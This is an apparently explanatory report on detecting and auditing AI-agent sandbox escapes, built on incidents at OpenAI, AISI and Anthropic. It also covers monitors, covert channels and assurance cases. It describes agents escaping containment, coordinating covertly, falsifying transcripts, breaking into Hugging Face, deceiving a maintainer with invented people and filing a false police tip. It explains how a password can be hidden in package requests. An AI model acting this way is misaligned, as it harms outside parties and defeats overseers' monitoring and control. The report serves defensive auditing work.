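OpenAI says it is adding tripwires and automated probers that regularly test whether controls are working. The changes follow an incident in which several alerts fired.

### Four warnings at OpenAI

By 26 May 2026, agents had found a way to reach the internet through OpenAI's internal package service. From then until 19 July, people or software at OpenAI detected something wrong at least four times.

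| Date | Sign of trouble | What staff understood | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | That agents were doing both | No response appears in OpenAI's report |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | That agents in a cyber evaluation were using the package service as a message board and a way across the network | Nothing |
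| 4–5 July | An outage of the package service, then an alert | That someone had gained administrator rights over the service | The service, until a rebuilt version went online on 6 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual calls to identity services | That the calls came from a cyber evaluation and, a day later, that agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | The evaluation |

The May warning came from people, and it was early. OpenAI dates the agents' first note on the message board to 12 May, and their first internet access through the package service to the evening of 26 May. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload got online by another route and used credentials they found online to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence linking this activity to the July attack, but its agents were acting on Hugging Face's site with other people's credentials more than six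 weeks before the break-in.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package service. The monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the responders correctly identified the evaluation and found the message board and the misuse of the service. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't have to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. Scanning a network is normal in a test of hacking ability, so this scan probably looked less alarming than it would have elsewhere. By the standard of most alert systems, the sensor, the rule and most of the triage had worked. The run continued for another week, until the agents' heavy use of the package service took the service down late on 4 July.

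During the repairs on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes, and took the service offline. The leaders of incident detection and response still did not know about the message board, or what the messages between agents meant, although responders had found the board on 27 June and another team had seen it in May.

Early on 8 July, after the three blocked attempts of 6 July, an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt service. On 9 July, the network controls blocked another agent's attempt to connect to the internet, but the agent found a way round them. A blocked connection means the firewall worked, but it is also a sign that an agent is trying to leave the sandbox. In its account, OpenAI mentions no alert about either event, or about anything else until 19 July.

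Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. remio's *OpenAI AI Agents Breach Sandbox, Target Hugging Face* reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and around 700 of them took part in the attack.

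Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert that led to the discovery of the Hugging Face compromise. The alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the compromise. By OpenAI's account, no alert caught the Hugging Face attack itself. OpenAI found it because other agents triggered an alert six days later and the two companies then matched their records on 20 July. Hugging Face might have made the connection anyway, because it already had the name of OpenAI's package server.

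Responders were also slower than the agents on 19 July. They began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took control of a host machine. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

An auditor who had seen only the alerts from 6 to 18 July would have found none, even though agents reached the internet and broke into another company during that time. The three earlier warnings should have made the auditor trust the absence of alerts much less, because they showed that agents in this environment were already looking for ways out. A 5% prior chance of a breach would therefore have been far too low. With a prior of 50%, the chance of a breach given no alerts would have been about 31%, even if the system caught 60% of breaches.

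### Whether the new monitoring would have caught it

In August, OpenAI claimed that the monitoring it deployed after the attack would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The new system checks the models' reasoning and tool calls for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI had previously monitored reasoning mainly when its staff used models for coding, and did little such monitoring of the research workloads in which the attack happened.

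The claim is believable. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and a model that reads thousands of messages about escaping a sandbox should flag some of them. OpenAI also ran preliminary experiments with an existing safeguard, in which a second model reviews risky tool calls before they run. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. Connecting a working monitor to systems that had none should improve detection.

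OpenAI's replay of the July activity had the benefit of hindsight and covered only one incident. At 95% confidence, one detection in one trial is compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%. Counting each of the 700 agents as a separate detection would add little evidence, because they shared methods and messages.

The warning time also depends on which event would have triggered the page. Agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, about 76 hours after they had regained internet access. OpenAI later put the warning time at more than 30 hours and said the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. If the figure is close to 30 hours, the alert in the replay followed an escape on the night of 9 July, not the first internet access on 8 July. The monitor may have missed the earlier access, or OpenAI may not have included those runs.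 An auditor would ask for the time of every flag in the replay, starting in May.

A replay of known attacks doesn't measure false alarms either. If the monitor flags one harmless run in 1,000 and the company does 100,000 runs a day, staff will get 100 false alarms a day and may close the 9 July alert along with them. OpenAI could run the same version of the monitor on a large random sample of ordinary runs and publish how many it flagged. The monitor also depends on transcripts, some of which agents had falsified.

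Most importantly, alerting responders does not in itself stop a run. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders received an alert, understood much of it and let the run continue. A day's warning would have helped only if OpenAI had made a different decision.

OpenAI has changed its rules for that decision. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. If the teams can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. If these rules had applied on 19 July and staff had met both targets, the evaluation would have stopped by about 13:03, before agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

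Anthropic has removed the wait for some actions. After its July incidents, it introduced a classifier that looks for attempts to escape or to reach the internet unexpectedly. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and notifies a person. Stopping the activity before anyone has understood it is usually right when an agent works faster than its supervisors. But each false alarm ends a legitimate run, so staff may come under pressure to make the classifier less sensitive. The auditor should therefore ask for a record of every change to its threshold.

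The best evidence for OpenAI's claim would come from events that its engineers hadn't seen when they built the monitor. The escape of 20 September, a month after the claim, is one such event. An auditor would want to know whether the monitor or something else detected it, and how many minutes detection took.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which an alert led to a stop within an hour, although the agents hadn't broken out. Seven models were trying to solve challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to escape into AISI's systems.

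In ten of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

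On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It learned the full extent of the problem later, by scanning the transcripts of all 122 runs and having experts read them.

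The alert depended on the agent using Tor to get round some of the restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. Had it used an ordinary connection, its traffic would have looked much more like the downloads that AISI allowed, and the monitoring might have missed it. The rule detected an unusual way of connecting and didn't test whether the agent was attacking anyone. AISI acknowledges that its general monitoring caught the activity after the fact, and that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

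Whether this counts as a failure of containment depends on what AISI had permitted. General permission to use the internet would cover everything the agents did, while permission only to download tools would cover none of the 19 actions, even though the sandbox itself worked. AISI had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. According to OpenAI, AISI judged the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions unsanctioned because they involved real outside accounts and services and weren't needed for the task. A SIEM rule could have checked for some of this, for example by raising an alert whenever an agent created an account on an outside site.

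AISI now plans to monitor evaluations in real time, with the ability to block actions, and to control more tightly which sites the agents may reach. A short list of approved sites would also make alerts more useful, because staff would no longer have to pick out a harmful connection from thousands of allowed ones.

### Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

Anthropic's October disclosure also concerns agents that were allowed to use the internet. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the instructions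 barred Claude from logging in or sharing personal information, but didn't forbid it to submit forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

The agent sent a normal form to a normal website, so there was nothing for network monitoring to flag. The only system that seems to have reacted was the police's own spam filter, which stopped the message without anyone realising that an AI model had written it. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October and they searched their records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic had discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it and nine days before telling the police. The police department called the delay unacceptable.

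The other cases needed different kinds of detection. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to finish its calculation there. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or after it closed the copy by accident. Mythos 5 obtained public data without paying the usual fee. One of these cases happened while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for ordinary work, so monitoring that covers only evaluations would have missed it. An alert on attempts to run commands on an outside server might have caught the first case. To catch the second, the system would have to distinguish the real form from the practice copy.

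Anthropic considers the effects minimal and the cases much less serious than its earlier break-ins. Its review is still under way and may find more cases. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that Anthropic tested its new tools for detecting and blocking such behaviour on the cases it had disclosed, and that the tools blocked every one. This result has the same weakness as OpenAI's replay, but it does show that the tools can block the incidents that led to them.

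### How long detection took

The table compares how long after the first known action the organisation running the agents received the first sign of it. The January and April incidents come from Anthropic's assessment of its four break-ins and its original disclosure of three of them.

| Incident | First known action | First sign | Delay | What revealed it | Time from first sign to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
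| OpenAI, first internet access through the package service | 26 May | About the same time | Little or none | Staff noticed | 40 days |
| OpenAI, renewed internet access | 8 July | 19 July | 11.5 days | An alert about other activity | About 5.5 hours |
| AISI, actions against outsiders | 25 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days | An alert about unusual data transfers | Within 1 hour |
| Anthropic, January break-in | January | August | About 7 months | Transcript review | The run had ended |
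| Anthropic, earliest of the three July disclosures | April | Late July | About 3 months | Transcript review | The run had ended |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | Transcript review | The run had ended |

Alerts caught problems within days, while transcript reviews took months, partly because the reviews covered old runs that nobody had watched closely at the time. The first row shows that quick detection is not enough by itself. OpenAI's staff noticed the problem almost at once, but the route stayed open for 40 days.

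Even the shortest of these delays is long compared with how fast an agent can act. The Hugging Face attack went from one server to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours, so an alert after three days would have come too late to prevent the damage, though it would have helped with the clean-up.

The delays in the table are also probably shorter than is typical, because the table leaves out incidents that nobody has detected yet. When Anthropic found its January break-in in August, the longest known delay at the company rose from about three months to about seven. An auditor who wants to use a company's average delay should therefore ask how far back the company has searched. The auditor should also treat 90 days without alerts as less reassuring if they ended last week than if they ended a year ago and somebody has since reviewed them.

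## Formal proof and the assurance case

Red-team tests, logs and alerts can all miss a boundary crossing that nobody tried or noticed. A formal proof is meant to close this gap. It reasons from a description of a system to a conclusion about everything that system can do, in logical steps that a computer program usually checks. Nobody could test Dijkstra's multiplier on every pair of numbers, but a proof that each stage of the circuit works covers all the pairs.

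### The confinement problem

The computer scientist Butler Lampson asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) how to run a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller. Suppose a customer runs a stranger's tax program on her accounts. The program needs to read the accounts to do its job, so an access rule can't block it from reading them. If it then leaks them to its owner, the customer will generally see no sign of the leak.

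The program could write the accounts to a file that the program's owner can read, which Lampson called a storage channel. It could also hide them in an output it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, which he called a legitimate channel. Or it could alternate between keeping the processor busy and leaving it idle, in a pattern that another program detects from changes in its own speed. Lampson reserved "covert channel" for cases like this, though many people now use the term for hidden storage channels too. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, explains that a timing channel conveys information through when something happens rather than what happens.

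In the 90-day example, the agent used a storage channel when one copy left a file for another in the package store, and a legitimate channel when it put the password in package names on day 58. Blocking requests for nonexistent packages wouldn't close the legitimate channel, because the agent could still encode the password in its choice of real packages. If it can choose among 1,024 of them, each choice carries ten bits, and 14 requests are enough for a random 20-character password. Anyone who knows the code and can read the registry's request log can recover the password.

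Lampson's simplest remedy was to forbid a confined program to call any other program, but a coding agent under that rule couldn't fetch packages. A looser rule allows the calls if the other program is trustworthy or also confined. The package proxy has open internet access, so the company has to trust it. Lampson proposed that the caller should decide what goes through any channel that has to stay open. The company could do this by choosing the packages before each run, putting them in a read-only folder and disconnecting the proxy, so that the agent can't send out a password hidden in a package request.

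Engineers can often close storage and legitimate channels without slowing the system much. Closing timing channels slows it more, because the machine has to give each program a fixed share of the processor whether the program needs it or not. Even a slow channel can matter. At one bit a second, an agent could send the password in a little over two minutes and almost a megabyte in 90 days.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

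seL4 is a very small kernel that leaves most services, such as file systems and network drivers, to ordinary programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia published a proof, checked line by line by software, that its C code does only what its specification allows. The code had 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and work on the proof exposed another 144.

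The specification describes mathematically what each request to the kernel may do, and the proof matches every step the code can take to a step that the specification permits. Later proofs derive security properties from the specification. One shows that a program can change only the memory it has permission to change. Another, from 2013, shows that programs in one partition can't use the kernel to get information about another partition, except through channels that the configuration allows. For one type of processor, researchers also proved that the compiled program matches the C code, so an auditor doesn't have to trust the compiler.

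For the parts of a sandbox it covers, a formal proof is stronger evidence than any number of clean tests. If no sequence of requests can overwrite another partition's memory, an agent won't find one however many times it tries. A proof is therefore about the best possible support for the prior confidence that Rushby and colleagues combine with clean runs. It still depends on assumptions that the auditor has to check separately.

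| What the proofs assume | How the assumption could fail in a sandbox |
|---|---|
| The hardware behaves as the model describes | The processor has a design flaw, or a device writes directly to memory that it shouldn't reach |
| The start-up code puts the kernel in the right initial state | Someone alters the loader, which then starts a different kernel |
| The configuration grants only the intended permissions | An engineer gives two copies of the agent access to the same memory |
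| Timing is outside the security claim | Two copies signal to each other by slowing down a shared processor |

Few companies could use the seL4 proofs directly, because most sandboxes depend on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. In 2021 researchers at Columbia University modified KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, so that a small core protects each virtual machine's memory, and proved that the core does so. Firecracker runs on KVM, but a company that runs it on the ordinary version can't rely on that proof.

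### Proofs about network rules

Firewall rules are much easier to analyse than a kernel because they are short and have an exact meaning. An IPv4 packet's addresses, ports and protocol number take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10^31 combinations. Testing every combination at a billion packets a second would take hundreds of trillions of years.

An analysis program instead starts with the set of all packets that a sandboxed machine could send, removes the ones that each rule drops, and follows the rest through the network. If any packet that the company hasn't permitted can reach the internet, the program produces one as an example. Amazon Web Services offers a tool that works out reachability from a customer's configuration in this way, without sending any traffic.

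In the 90-day example, such a program would find that IPv4 packets can leave only by going to the proxy. No rule drops IPv6 packets, so the program would produce an IPv6 packet as a counterexample, and an engineer who had never thought about IPv6 would learn of the gap. A program that models only IPv4 would miss the gap. Its proof that the firewall blocks everything except traffic to the proxy would be valid for the model, which leaves out IPv6.

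The analysis also covers the firewall's rules rather than the running firewall, so on day 41 it would have given the same result during the outage as before it. It also tracks packets rather than the information they carry. When the agent requests a package, the proxy receives the agent's packet and sends a new one to the registry. No packet from the sandbox can therefore reach the registry, even though the password reached it.

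### What the model leaves out

Every proof about a sandbox is a proof about a model of it, and the model contains only what someone chose to include. Hardware can make that model wrong even when the software hasn't changed. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors. These processors ran some instructions before checking permissions, which left traces that an ordinary program could use to work out the contents of the kernel's memory. A proof that relied on those permission checks was still mathematically valid, but its conclusion was false on those machines. OpenAI's agents later passed secrets between virtual machines through shared hardware, a channel that a proof about network rules or memory permissions would also omit.

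A shared service can have the same effect. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about sandboxing, describes how a group called Parameter Labs got into ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT shows small web applications in a sandbox within its page. The page's mathematics keyboard accepted messages from inside that sandbox, and Parameter used it to insert content outside the sandbox. The browser still correctly enforced ChatGPT's short list of domains allowed to supply scripts, but the list included YouTube, and a YouTube service would return a script the attacker chose. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

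An auditor who receives a proof should therefore first ask for its list of assumptions and compare that list with the machines. The comparison depends on inspection, tests and human judgement, so it isn't itself a proof, and the people doing it might overlook something such as IPv6.

### Whether sandboxing is enough

Depending on a sandbox may be a mistake if nobody can prove the whole of it secure. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, takes up this question in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), though he says he is mostly trying to referee other people's arguments. He starts with the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped through unknown flaws in the package proxy. He adds that when OpenAI rebuilt the proxy in July, it left unpatched a kernel vulnerability that had been public for weeks.

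An auditor would need different evidence for those two failures. A record of installed software versions would have revealed the missing patch, but neither that record nor a proof of the firewall rules could have revealed flaws that nobody knew about.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes two sides of the wider dispute over these incidents. Many security practitioners think the companies simply neglected basic precautions. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believed that an openly available model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have made this kind of escape in most networks. He thought people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had more secure sandboxes. AI safety researchers have mostly treated the incidents as alignment failures, meaning that the agents' goals and behaviour weren't what their developers intended. They expect the problem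 to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

The essay takes a middle position. It accepts that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but regards controlling more capable agents as an unsolved problem, and calls for new research, usable tools and organisational changes that get companies to adopt them. That position seems about right for an auditor too. The unpatched kernel and the ignored warnings support the security practitioners' view of what happened in July. But Ptacek made his remark the day after OpenAI's disclosure, before investigators had published anything about how hundreds of agents worked together. Controls that would have stopped last year's agent may also fail against a more capable one.

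Green also raises a problem that strengthening each agent's sandbox wouldn't solve. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Green observes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. If the agents were people's personal assistants and the shared cache were e-mail or Slack, this would supply the ingredients of a worm, which spreads by making each victim pass it on. Green notes that nobody has yet seen such a worm in the wild. It could spread while every agent stayed inside its own virtual machine, and a proof that the machines were isolated in memory would remain true.

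Sandboxing alone can support only some of the claims in an assurance case. It can keep an agent from writing to the host's disk, but it can't make a message harmless once the company has allowed the agent to send it.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

No single item of evidence is enough, so the auditor needs a disciplined way to combine several. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil use an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions and doubts. An assurance case for a safety claim is called a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

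According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems. To make a safety case from these measures, the company would have to state what each one prevents, cite evidence that it does, and explain why together they justify restarting training.

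An assurance case breaks the main claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to check. For example, a company might claim that its firewall blocked all traffic except traffic to the proxy, and cite as evidence a probe that failed to connect to an outside server. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and a defeater is a reason why it might not.

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim itself. For example, the cloud provider's records show a connection to a different server.
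- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The probe script may have crashed before it sent anything.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. The probe may have worked perfectly, but under a user account with stricter firewall rules than the agent's.

The author has to answer each defeater with more evidence, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt visible in the document.

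### An assurance case for the 90 days

The company wants to claim that, from day 1 to day 90, no agent caused anything to leave the company's network except permitted package requests. If the auditor has found the web page that an agent fetched on day 33 and the password that another sent on day 58, either one rebuts the claim, regardless of the other evidence.

Customers will still want to know whether anything else got out. The auditor can use five sub-claims to build a case for the narrower claim that there was no other crossing of this sort. Suppose the company kept a configuration snapshot for nearly every run and sent the auditor the latest hash of its log each day, and the cloud provider sent the auditor a record of every outside connection.

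**The boundary description is complete.** The best evidence is a list of everything the agent can reach or influence, checked by someone other than the designer against the provider's record of actual connections. The main doubt is whether the list covers what other systems might do on the agent's behalf. Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to test some virtual-machine software, but its environment couldn't run virtual machines, so the agent ran the tests through GitHub Actions, a service that executes code on GitHub's computers. This was harmless, and Willison admired it, but a diagram of the agent's own sandbox would not have included those computers.

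The company in the example has a similar gap. Its agent writes code, the code leaves through the command channel, and a build server with internet access runs it. Anything the agent put in the code could act from there.

The description must also cover what the agent may do with each service. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) discusses an agent whose permissions limited which part of a gym's booking system it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. Even a perfect list of permitted connections would not have revealed that problem.

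**The configuration was in force.** Snapshots from 29,960 of the 30,000 runs and the host's record of when the firewall was running are strong evidence on this sub-claim. They show that the configuration was never in force for IPv6, and was not in force for any traffic during six hours on day 41. For IPv4 traffic during the rest of the period, the sub-claim is well supported except in the 40 runs without a snapshot.

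To show that **the mechanism resists this agent**, the company would ideally have proofs for the small, critical parts and, for everything else, a red-team test by testers who have shown they can find planted flaws. There could still be a flaw that neither the designers nor the testers thought of, and that possibility is hard to dismiss for an ordinary virtual machine. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which GPT-5.6-Cyber succeeded often enough to remove the tester's doubts. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface, meaning too many parts that an attacker can try to exploit. Even an innocuous feature like a display adds to the attack surface.

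**The records are complete.** The auditor can match the provider's connection record against the proxy's log, and use the daily hashes to check that nobody has since removed entries. But the provider can't read encrypted traffic, and traffic between two machines on the same host never reaches its equipment. Its record for day 41 includes about three gigabytes that went to addresses shared by many websites. Nobody kept the contents, so the auditor can't tell whether this was a software update or the company's source code.

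**Someone would have detected a crossing.** Staged crossings are the best evidence for this claim, and 19 of the company's 20 raised an alert. But the red team staged only crossings it could think of. Nobody at the company noticed the password on day 58 until the auditor asked for a list of nonexistent packages. If an agent had encoded the password in its choice of real packages, probably nobody would have noticed.

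A company can sometimes make all five sub-claims less important by keeping valuable information out of the sandbox. Willison describes a sandbox from the software company Deno in which the agent sees a placeholder instead of a password. A proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real password when the agent contacts an approved site, so a leaked placeholder is useless. This wouldn't have helped on day 58 unless the company had first removed the password from the code the agent was repairing.

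### Five sub-claims at 95%

Suppose another company has no known crossings, and its auditor is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims. The auditor's confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75%. In 100 such audits, each sub-claim would be false about five times. If those failures all fell in different audits, about 25 of the 100 would contain a false sub-claim. If the sub-claims are independent, the confidence that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. To guarantee 95% confidence in all five, the auditor would need 99% confidence in each.

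The case supports containment with two arguments, so containment may have held even if one of the sub-claims is false. In the first, nothing got out if the boundary description is complete, the configuration was in force and the mechanism resists the agent. In the second, nothing got out if the description and the records are complete, someone would have detected a crossing, and no crossing was found. The completeness of the description is the only sub-claim that both arguments need.

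| How the doubts are related | Chance that all five sub-claims are true | Chance that nothing crossed |
|---|---|---|
| In the worst possible way | 75% | At least 85% |
| Independent | 77% | At least 94% |
| The last four sub-claims always fail together | 90% | At least 90% |

The bottom row shows the case where one platform supplies nearly all of a company's evidence. The five sub-claims are then more likely to all be true together, but the second line of support adds nothing because it fails whenever the first does.

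This arrangement is easy to create by accident. A company might run its firewall, snapshot recorder, log forwarder and alert sensors on the same host, under the same administrator account. An agent that gained control of the account could open the firewall, record a false snapshot, drop log entries and silence the sensors. OpenAI's agents did part of this on 19 July, when they took over a host machine.

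Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, would all be wrong about once in 3.2 million cases. But if there is a 4% chance that an intruder controlled the host and could falsify everything on it, the chance that all five are wrong may be about 4%. A sixth record from the same host doesn't help, but a record from a separate organisation, such as the cloud provider's list of connections, can help if the credentials on the host don't give access to the provider's records.

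These percentages are a check on the argument rather than a measurement, since an auditor has no good way to tell 95% confidence in a boundary description from 90%. The calculation is still useful because it shows which doubt to work on and keeps the auditor from placing high confidence in a conclusion that depends on five sub-claims, each only fairly well supported.

### The danger of arguing for a conclusion

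Nancy Leveson, a longtime critic of safety cases, argued in 2011 that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. She proposed that they look instead for ways the system could be unsafe.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people involved had treated it largely as paperwork. They had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A company whose sandbox has run for 90 days without an alert could easily make the same mistake.

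Defenders of assurance cases reply that the method can include a search for failure if its users record defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) and don't accept the claim until they have dealt with them. They can also point out that an auditor who writes no argument is just as open to bias but harder to criticise, because outsiders have no written case in which to spot an omission, such as a failure to mention the build server.

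This answers only part of Leveson's objection, since a company can list and rebut 50 weak defeaters while leaving out the serious one. It helps to have one person argue that containment held and another, with equal access to the records and no stake in a favourable result, argue that it failed. The company can also test its reviewers as it tests its red team, for example by slipping a probe result from the wrong user account into a draft and seeing whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the reviewers' approval is much weaker evidence that the rest of the draft is sound.

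### Two audit opinions

A careless auditor might write this about the 90-day example:

> In our opinion, the company's sandbox was secure and containment held throughout the 90 days. An independent red team could not escape. The company's append-only log and security alerts show no breach.

The opinion doesn't specify the boundary, the kinds of crossing or the agent. The company hired the red team, which attacked a copy of the sandbox on a single day. The log may well be intact, but it contains the password, in requests that look ordinary. A customer who relied on this opinion wouldn't know to change the password.

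The evidence supports a longer and less comfortable opinion:

> We examined whether the coding agents listed in the appendix caused anything to leave the company's network between day 1 and day 90, other than requests to the package proxy for packages from the approved registries. In our opinion, containment did not hold. On day 33 an agent used the proxy to fetch a web page, and on day 58 an agent sent parts of a password to a public registry in the names of nonexistent packages. The firewall did not operate as designed. It never had a rule for IPv6, and it was down for six hours on day 41. About three gigabytes left the host during the outage, and we could not establish what they contained, so we express no conclusion about those six hours. Records that the cloud provider sent us, which cover both IPv4 and IPv6, give us reasonable assurance that no agent connected directly to an address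 outside the network during the other 2,154 hours. Apart from the events on days 33 and 58, nothing came to our attention to suggest that an agent misused the proxy. An agent could have hidden information in its choice of real packages, and our work would probably not have revealed it. We did not examine messages between copies of the agent, signals through shared hardware, or what the agents' code did after it left the sandbox. Our opinion does not apply to later versions of the agents or the sandbox.

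The auditor gives reasonable assurance about direct connections, even though half of the firewall never worked, because the provider would have recorded any connection that got through. The auditor uses the weaker, negative wording for the proxy, because the provider can see that a request left but not what it meant. The company now knows to change the password, add the IPv6 rule, find out what it can about the three gigabytes, and check what its build server has been running.
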